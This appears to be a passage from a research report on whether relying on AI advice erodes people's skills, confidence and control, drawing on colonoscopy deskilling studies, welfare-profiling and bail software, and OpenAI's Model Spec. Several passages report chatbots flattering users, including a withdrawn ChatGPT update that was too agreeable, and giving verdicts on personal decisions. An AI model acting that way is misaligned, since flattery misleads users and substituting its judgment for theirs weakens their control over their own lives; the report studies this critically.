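*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about established skills. It covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

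The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths, or explain in detail how they selected patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods.

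A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
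|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the gain nearly disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

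Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided performance. If so, the loss of skill may be temporary. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss among doctors who depend on AI. The experienced doctors gained nothing from using AI, so they may never have relied on it, and the inexperienced ones were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. A three-year study by Okumura and co-authors, in which doctors' performance without AI held steady, has the same limitation. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study "a reassuring signal".

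Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the medical evidence doesn't establish how much harm relying on AI does or how long the harm lasts. This conclusion is fair, even though the review's nine main studies don't include the Norwegian trial.

In a survey of 299 employees at UK organisations that had introduced AI, daily users were the most likely to report deferring to AI and having difficulty working without it. This is weak evidence of dependency, because the survey recorded people's impressions at one point in time and didn't test what they could do. People who already found their work difficult may have used AI more.

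Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, a lost skill matters if a person needs it to see her situation accurately, judge what is important to her or act on her values. Ruth could forget how to compare two pensions without losing much control over her life, as long as she had a reliable calculator. It would be more serious if she could no longer tell how much she minded seeing less of her children. We can't learn from studies of fractions or colonoscopies whether AI advice weakens that ability.

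### Do people lose confidence?

People who doubt themselves are more likely to follow an AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which an AI gave a different answer from the one a participant had already given. Participants adopted the AI's answer in 82% of the cases where they had been least confident and 36% of those where they had been most confident. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis. If AI advice also made people less confident, each decision could leave them more inclined to defer.

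The best evidence suggests that AI advice makes people more confident. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or none. Those who received it ended up more confident in both the AI and themselves.

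Some of that confidence was probably misplaced. The researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who chose to get the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed important information.

Colombatto and colleagues asked people who had just planned an event how confident they had been in planning it. Those who had received advice were therefore rating their performance with help, and might still have felt unsure about planning the next event alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and co-authors that comes closer to testing whether people feel confident without help. People's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and those who had worked with a confident AI remained more confident after they stopped working with it.

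These results fit a different version of the argument, in which people feel as capable as ever while AI does more of their thinking. If Ruth made good decisions with a chatbot's help and credited her own judgment, she would see no reason to practise deciding without it. She would then be less likely than someone who felt helpless to notice that she was losing control. This version is also a conjecture, since nobody has measured people's confidence and their unaided judgment over years of asking AI for advice.

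### When institutions take the AI's input for granted

An institution takes an AI's input for granted when it plans its work around the AI's answer and leaves little room for anyone to reach a different one. Polish job centres came close to this with a system much simpler than a chatbot. According to GISWatch, between 2014 and 2019 clerks interviewed unemployed people and entered their answers into software, which calculated a profile that determined the help each person could apply for.

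The government originally meant the software to advise clerks, who could refuse its result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, clerks refused it in just under one in 100 cases. They most often accepted the result because they lacked the time to consider a case in detail, but they also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

A low rate of refusals doesn't prove deference, since the clerks may have agreed with most of the profiles, so their reasons for accepting them are better evidence. A clerk formally has the final say, but if she accepts a profile because she has no time to consider it, she has let the software's judgment replace her own. One who accepts it out of fear of her supervisor may privately disagree with it, but the applicant gets the same result.

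The result was different in Kentucky, which required judges to use risk assessments of defendants. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who studied the change, said that "judges were going back to their prior ways".

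The judges may have resisted the software more than the clerks did because they had more authority, had less reason to fear a supervisor, and already had their own ways of deciding about bail. These two cases suggest that officials who are required to consult software will defer to it only if they also lack the time, standing or habits to decide for themselves.

An institution can create those conditions without meaning to. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills once they believe AI will take over a task, even if it can't do the task yet. For example, a firm that expects to rely on AI might stop training junior staff to judge loan applications. When its experienced staff retired, the firm would have nobody left who could check the AI's judgment, so its managers would depend on the AI.

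### Why each step could seem ordinary

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how people in an organisation come to accept departures from their own standards. Her example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights. Because those shuttles had returned safely, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk over a series of launch decisions, each much like the one before it.

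People could give up control to AI in a similar way if they compared each step only with the previous one. Ruth might ask a chatbot for facts about a job, then for a list of pros and cons, then for a recommendation. Later, she might read the recommendation first and skip the list. Each change is small, but by the end she may be adopting the chatbot's judgment when she once asked it only for information. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes reviewed by people gradually fell, but the study didn't measure whether the reviewers felt they were losing control.

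The comparison with *Challenger* fails in at least two ways. The shuttle's engineers had a standard, which was that the seals shouldn't be damaged at all, but people have never agreed on how much advice is too much, so Ruth's growing use of a chatbot doesn't clearly depart from any standard. Her growing use may even be an improvement, whereas damage to a seal never was.

The shuttle also failed in public, and investigators could find the cause. If millions of people slowly gave up their judgment, there might be no accident to investigate. A bad decision about a job looks the same whether Ruth or a chatbot made it, and she may never learn how the other job would have turned out. So people could find it harder than NASA did to recognise and reverse a gradual loss of control, but it is also harder to establish that such a loss is happening.

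### Objections

People have long deferred to doctors, clergy and maps without losing control of society, which is reassuring about narrow advice. Someone who takes her doctor's advice about a rash or follows a map to a town can still make the rest of her decisions herself. But a chatbot will answer questions about her health, marriage, job and vote, so a habit of deferring to it could spread from one area of her life to the others.

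Clergy are a closer comparison, since in many places they advised people on nearly everything. But clergy and doctors are people, so they share many of the needs of those they advise, and they can refuse to carry out an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they have depended on people. If so, deferring to a priest leaves human judgment in the system in a way that deferring to an AI may not. Even so, religious authorities have sometimes used people's deference to control them.

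Another objection is that good advice can give people more control over their lives. If a chatbot tells Ruth that the new pension is worse than it looks, she can make a choice that fits her priorities better. Sharma and colleagues wouldn't call such advice disempowering. The objection is right about much of what people ask AI, but it doesn't apply when someone adopts a recommendation without considering whether it fits their priorities, which a norm of deferring would encourage.

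Severe cases were rare in Sharma and colleagues' study, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require them. The researchers point out that small distortions can add up, because a person who acts on someone else's values ends up in a situation that reflects those values. If Ruth refuses the job because a chatbot told her to, she will make her next decision in circumstances the chatbot helped create. Still, the low rates count against the idea that people are already handing over their lives on a large scale. If milder cases also stayed uncommon for years while more people used chatbots, that would be good evidence against the whole argument.

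Competition between AI companies might protect people too, since they can leave a chatbot that serves them badly. This works best for mistakes they can see. But companies could also gain customers by flattering them, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy suggest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition can even speed up the loss of control, because firms that insist on close human oversight may lose out to rivals that let AI decide.

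Norms can also reverse, even without a disaster. Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits, and Poland scrapped its profiling system after what GISWatch calls "a successful human rights intervention". But Kentucky's judges already knew how to decide without the software, and in Poland, people outside the job centres could challenge the system. A norm of deferring to AI would be harder to reverse if it had lasted long enough for people to lose the skills to work without AI, or if the officials and courts that could end it also relied on AI for advice.

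### Independent advisers and the power to dismiss them

Someone who asks several independent advisers has a better chance of noticing when one of them is wrong. Suppose Ruth asks an AI 100 yes-or-no questions, and it gets 90 right. With no other adviser, she has no warning about the ten mistakes. If she also asks a second AI that is right just as often and makes unrelated mistakes, the two will disagree on 18 questions. Those 18 include nine of the first AI's ten mistakes, so she knows which answers to check.

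The warning is weaker if the advisers aren't independent. If the second AI gives the first one's answer half the time, perhaps because both products use the same underlying model, the two will disagree on only four or five of the ten mistakes. Ruth might feel that she had gotten a second opinion on every question when she had gotten one on only about half.

A norm of asking AI could also make human advisers less independent, so Ruth could ask as many people as before but get fewer separate opinions. Her former colleague can give her a second opinion because he knows her and has seen other people take such jobs. If he asks the same chatbot before he answers, she may hear the chatbot's answer twice and take the agreement as confirmation. The same thing happens in a group vote when too many members follow one adviser.

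The power to dismiss an adviser matters because it limits how long bad advice can continue. People can use that power only if they can recognise bad advice, have somewhere else to turn, and won't be punished for leaving. Ruth can close a chatbot on her phone whenever she likes. A Polish clerk could refuse an individual profile, at some risk to herself, but she couldn't stop using the software.

Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with lawyers helps to separate depending on a service from being controlled by any one provider. A person may be unable to go to court without a lawyer, but she can dismiss hers and hire another who gives different advice. People could depend on AI in the same way if they had many independent systems to choose from. They would have much less control if their employer chose the system for them, or if every system on offer gave the same advice.

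## What keeps the decision with the person?

Several measures could let people consult an AI and still make up their own minds, but none has strong evidence behind it. OpenAI tells its models not to make big personal decisions for users, but its published test results give little evidence of whether the models follow this instruction. People who decide before they consult an AI keep a record of their own view, but often drop that view once they see the AI's answer. Workplace rules can protect employees who disagree with an AI if disagreeing is no harder or riskier for them than agreeing. Rules that make people disclose their AI use can easily backfire.

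### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer to a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" It should ask questions and weigh pros and cons with the user, which OpenAI called "guiding—not deciding".

In October, OpenAI (2025) added a similar rule to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Under the rule, models should help users find their own way instead of "making decisions for them". The rule has the highest of five levels of authority, so neither users nor companies that build products on the models can switch it off. In the example, a user who has lost interest in a man asks whether to break up with him. The model should reply that only the user can decide, then ask when the feelings began to change. It should not answer yes on the grounds that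 asking shows the relationship is over.

That forbidden reply is easy to criticise because it gives a verdict after two sentences from a stranger. Ruth's case is harder because she has described the salary, the pension and her children, and she wants to know what the chatbot would recommend. A tentative opinion with reasons might help her more than another question. The Model Spec also commits OpenAI to maximising users' autonomy, including their freedom to use the tool as they like. For Ruth, autonomy could mean making the decision herself or getting a straight answer when she asks for one, and the two conflict here.

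OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to present different views on contested moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a side. But this is only a default, and a company that builds an app on the model can have it argue for one side. OpenAI acknowledges that the app's users may not know the company has done this. A user could therefore defer to a moral opinion that the company chose.

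Withholding a verdict doesn't remove all influence either. The approved reply about the boyfriend asks what felt different when things started to change, which probably brings to mind more reasons for leaving than for staying. Landes and colleagues found that a recommendation without reasons influenced people as much as one with sensible reasons, so leaving out the recommendation may well reduce a chatbot's influence. However, they didn't test reasons without a recommendation.

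A chatbot could also question how someone is making a decision. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice its author hoped for. It concludes that when the stakes are high, an AI should often ask whether the person needs more information, more options or more people involved. Such questions might help Ruth realise that she never asked the firm about working from home. This is one author's informal comparison, not a trial. An advantage of the approach is that a chatbot can ask these questions and still give an opinion.

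OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the revision of 29 October 2026 organises it around five values, including human agency, and changes some of the models' default behaviour.

### Do the models obey?

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Each model replied to 596 short conversations. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models tested, scored the replies from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

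These figures can't show how often ChatGPT makes decisions for people. The conversations cover 225 parts of the Model Spec, so each part gets fewer than three conversations on average. A model that wrongly gave a verdict on one personal decision in five would still pass three out of three tests about half the time. The test also uses simple, everyday requests, and a model may be more likely to give a verdict when a user has pressed for one throughout a long conversation.

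Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. Some of the improvement since GPT-4o was to be expected, because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models. A more useful test would have independent raters read long conversations in which people ask what to do with their lives.

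### Why a company might want a decisive chatbot

A chatbot that won't give a verdict may lose customers to one that will. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people got what they came for than about how long they stay. But it also tracks whether they come back, and hopes they will subscribe. It argues that these goals align with users' own, because people return to a product that helps them. People might also return to one that flatters them or spares them a hard choice, and no one can tell from a count of return visits which of these reasons brought them back. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that friendliness "drives engagement and revenue".

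In early 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT too agreeable, and the company withdrew it and changed how it used feedback. User feedback still shapes the product, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it led to an update in March 2026 that cut unnecessary caveats. That could make answers clearer, but a caveat such as "I've only heard your side" is sometimes the most useful sentence in a reply. According to Releasebot, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering in October 2026 for people on its Free and Go plans but didn't change the main model on the Plus and Pro plans. The notes don't explain why, so this isn't enough to conclude that OpenAI flatters the customers who pay more.

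The evidence on whether users want directive answers is mixed. Claude users approved more often of conversations that Anthropic's software had flagged for disempowerment potential. But participants in Park and colleagues' study most often chose to consult an adviser who argued against the decision they favoured. Companies could learn more by asking people some weeks later whether they were glad of the advice. This seems practical, since Luettgau and colleagues followed up with their participants after two to three weeks.

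### Deciding first, then consulting

Under a "decide first, then consult" procedure, people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. For Ruth, it could work like this:

1. She writes down which way she is leaning, her main reasons and how sure she is.
2. She describes the job to the chatbot without revealing her preference, which gives it less to agree with.
3. She compares its answer with her notes, and changes her mind only if she can name the fact or argument that changed it.

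An app could enforce the first step by hiding its recommendation until the user has entered a view.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't prevent deference. The freelancers in Almog's study always answered first, and they still usually switched when the AI's recommendation differed from their answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that people defer more often when they are unsure, so deciding first may protect firm opinions better than tentative ones. Neither study shows whether people would have deferred more if they had seen the AI's answer first.

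The freelancers were about six percentage points less accurate using their own judgment than they would have been if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. If an AI has a proven record like this one, people who only want the right answer have little reason to decide first. Ruth has more reason to, since nobody knows how often chatbots are right about jobs like hers.

The procedure also takes time. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer was producing about 44 code changes a month by April 2026. If a reviewer spent five minutes writing down a view of each change before seeing the AI's review, checking one developer's work would take nearly four extra hours a month. Extra time doesn't guarantee better judgment, and it didn't make Almog's freelancers more accurate.

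A company that made users write a paragraph before seeing any advice would probably annoy many of them with the delay. In January 2026, OpenAI cut one model's thinking time because people preferred faster replies.

In the experiment reported by TRR 318, telling people to be careful hardly changed how they used an AI's advice. Asking them for their own reasons might work better, because they have to do some of the thinking to give one. Liu and colleagues found that people who asked for hints did better later than those who asked for answers. This supports the idea, but it can't show that an app would produce the same benefit by requiring people to ask for hints.

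The case for deciding first is stronger for groups. In the earlier example of 101 voters, the group keeps the 98% accuracy of an independent vote if members vote before they see the AI's answer. They could then count the AI's answer as five extra votes, which would raise the accuracy to almost 99%. Similarly, each member of a hiring panel could rank the candidates before anyone opens the AI's ranking.

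### A right to disagree at work

Staff may be afraid to overrule an AI even when their employer gives them the right to. Polish job centre clerks had that right but rarely used it, partly because they feared their supervisors.

A common safeguard, requiring employees to explain every decision to overrule the AI, encourages deference because agreeing takes less work. If a clerk disagrees with the software on four of her 20 daily cases and each explanation takes ten minutes, she can save 40 minutes a day by going along with it. Her employer could instead ask her to explain four cases picked at random, whether or not she agreed with the software, so that agreeing would save her no time.

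| Rule | Time if she overrules four results | Time if she accepts all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain every disagreement | 40 minutes | None |
| Explain four random cases | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

Under the second rule, she gains nothing by giving in. The employer also learns whether she had reasons for agreeing, which it never learns under the first rule. But some risky disagreements would go unexplained, so a hospital might want explanations for all of those and for an equal number of agreements.

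Employers can also make it safer to disagree with the AI by publishing how often it is wrong, since Bernstein's mock jurors were more lenient when they knew its error rate. They were also more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan twice, so a doctor might be easier to defend in court if she records her own reading before seeing the AI's and then looks at the scan again. The cases were hypothetical, and real juries may behave differently.

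None of this helps much if managers reward people for accepting AI output, for example by counting lines of AI-written code. Reassurance may not be enough either, since Almog's attempt to reassure workers didn't change how often they followed the AI.

### When disclosure backfires

If a rule requires Ruth to disclose that a chatbot recommended her plan, her manager can check it more carefully, and the people it affects can object to the AI's part in the decision. But people who admit to using AI are trusted less, so an unenforceable rule mostly penalises those who obey it. It could also make AI use look rarer than it is, because only honest users would report it.

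Enforcing a disclosure rule could lead employees to reject good advice to look independent, as some workers in Almog's study seem to have done when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI.

Reducing the penalty for admitting AI use may work better than catching more people who hide it. In the earlier example, Ruth was better off being honest only if her chance of getting caught was above two in three. If her colleagues became more tolerant and she lost one point of trust instead of two for admitting her AI use, that threshold would fall to one in three.

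Disclosure should therefore be safest where AI use is already ordinary, as at Microsoft, where reviewers did not detectably penalise code labelled as AI-assisted. Elsewhere, an employer that only wants to know how much its staff rely on AI could survey them anonymously, which might also correct their mistaken beliefs about one another. Named disclosure makes more sense when someone else has a stake in a particular decision, such as a job applicant whom an AI helped to reject. The applicant needs to know whether the AI summarised her CV or recommended turning her down, not just that AI was used.

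### Decisions reserved for people

Some groups may prefer to keep AI out of certain decisions altogether. Public opinion would support them in a few cases, since the Americans surveyed by Eriksson and colleagues strongly disapproved of relying on AI to decide how to vote or which friends to keep. But a ban would be hard to enforce, because nobody can see what a voter asks a chatbot at home. Judges commonly forbid jurors to research the case online, and courts have similar difficulty enforcing that rule.

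Ruth and her husband might find it easier to keep a custom of talking to each other before either of them asks a chatbot about a decision that affects them both. He has a stake in her choice, so he would have grounds to object if she skipped that conversation, and he would probably notice. She could still consult the chatbot afterwards.

### People with nobody else to ask

Discouraging people from consulting AI could hurt those who need advice most. In the YouGov poll of young people in England, one in ten of those who turn to AI said they had nobody else. Advice to "talk to someone you trust" is of little use to them. OpenAI says it added rules in December 2025 under which its models should encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk of harm. This is sensible for most teenagers, but it may fail those whose parents are the problem.

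Caution could also widen existing inequalities. Forethought suggests that as AI improves, people who rely on it more may become more successful and influential. If so, a stigma against asking AI for advice would harm someone with no lawyer or financial adviser far more than someone with both.

Personal advice left people no happier in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, so it is easy to overstate what people would lose without it. But well-being is a poor measure of whether someone learned something useful, such as that she was entitled to a pension.

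The worry is a good reason to aim these measures at deference rather than at consulting AI. A chatbot can explain a tenancy agreement or list the signs of an abusive relationship without deciding whether anyone should move out. Sometimes that is too reserved. If a user says her partner has started hitting her, she most needs to hear that she is in danger and where she can get help, and a reply that only she can decide what's right leaves this out.
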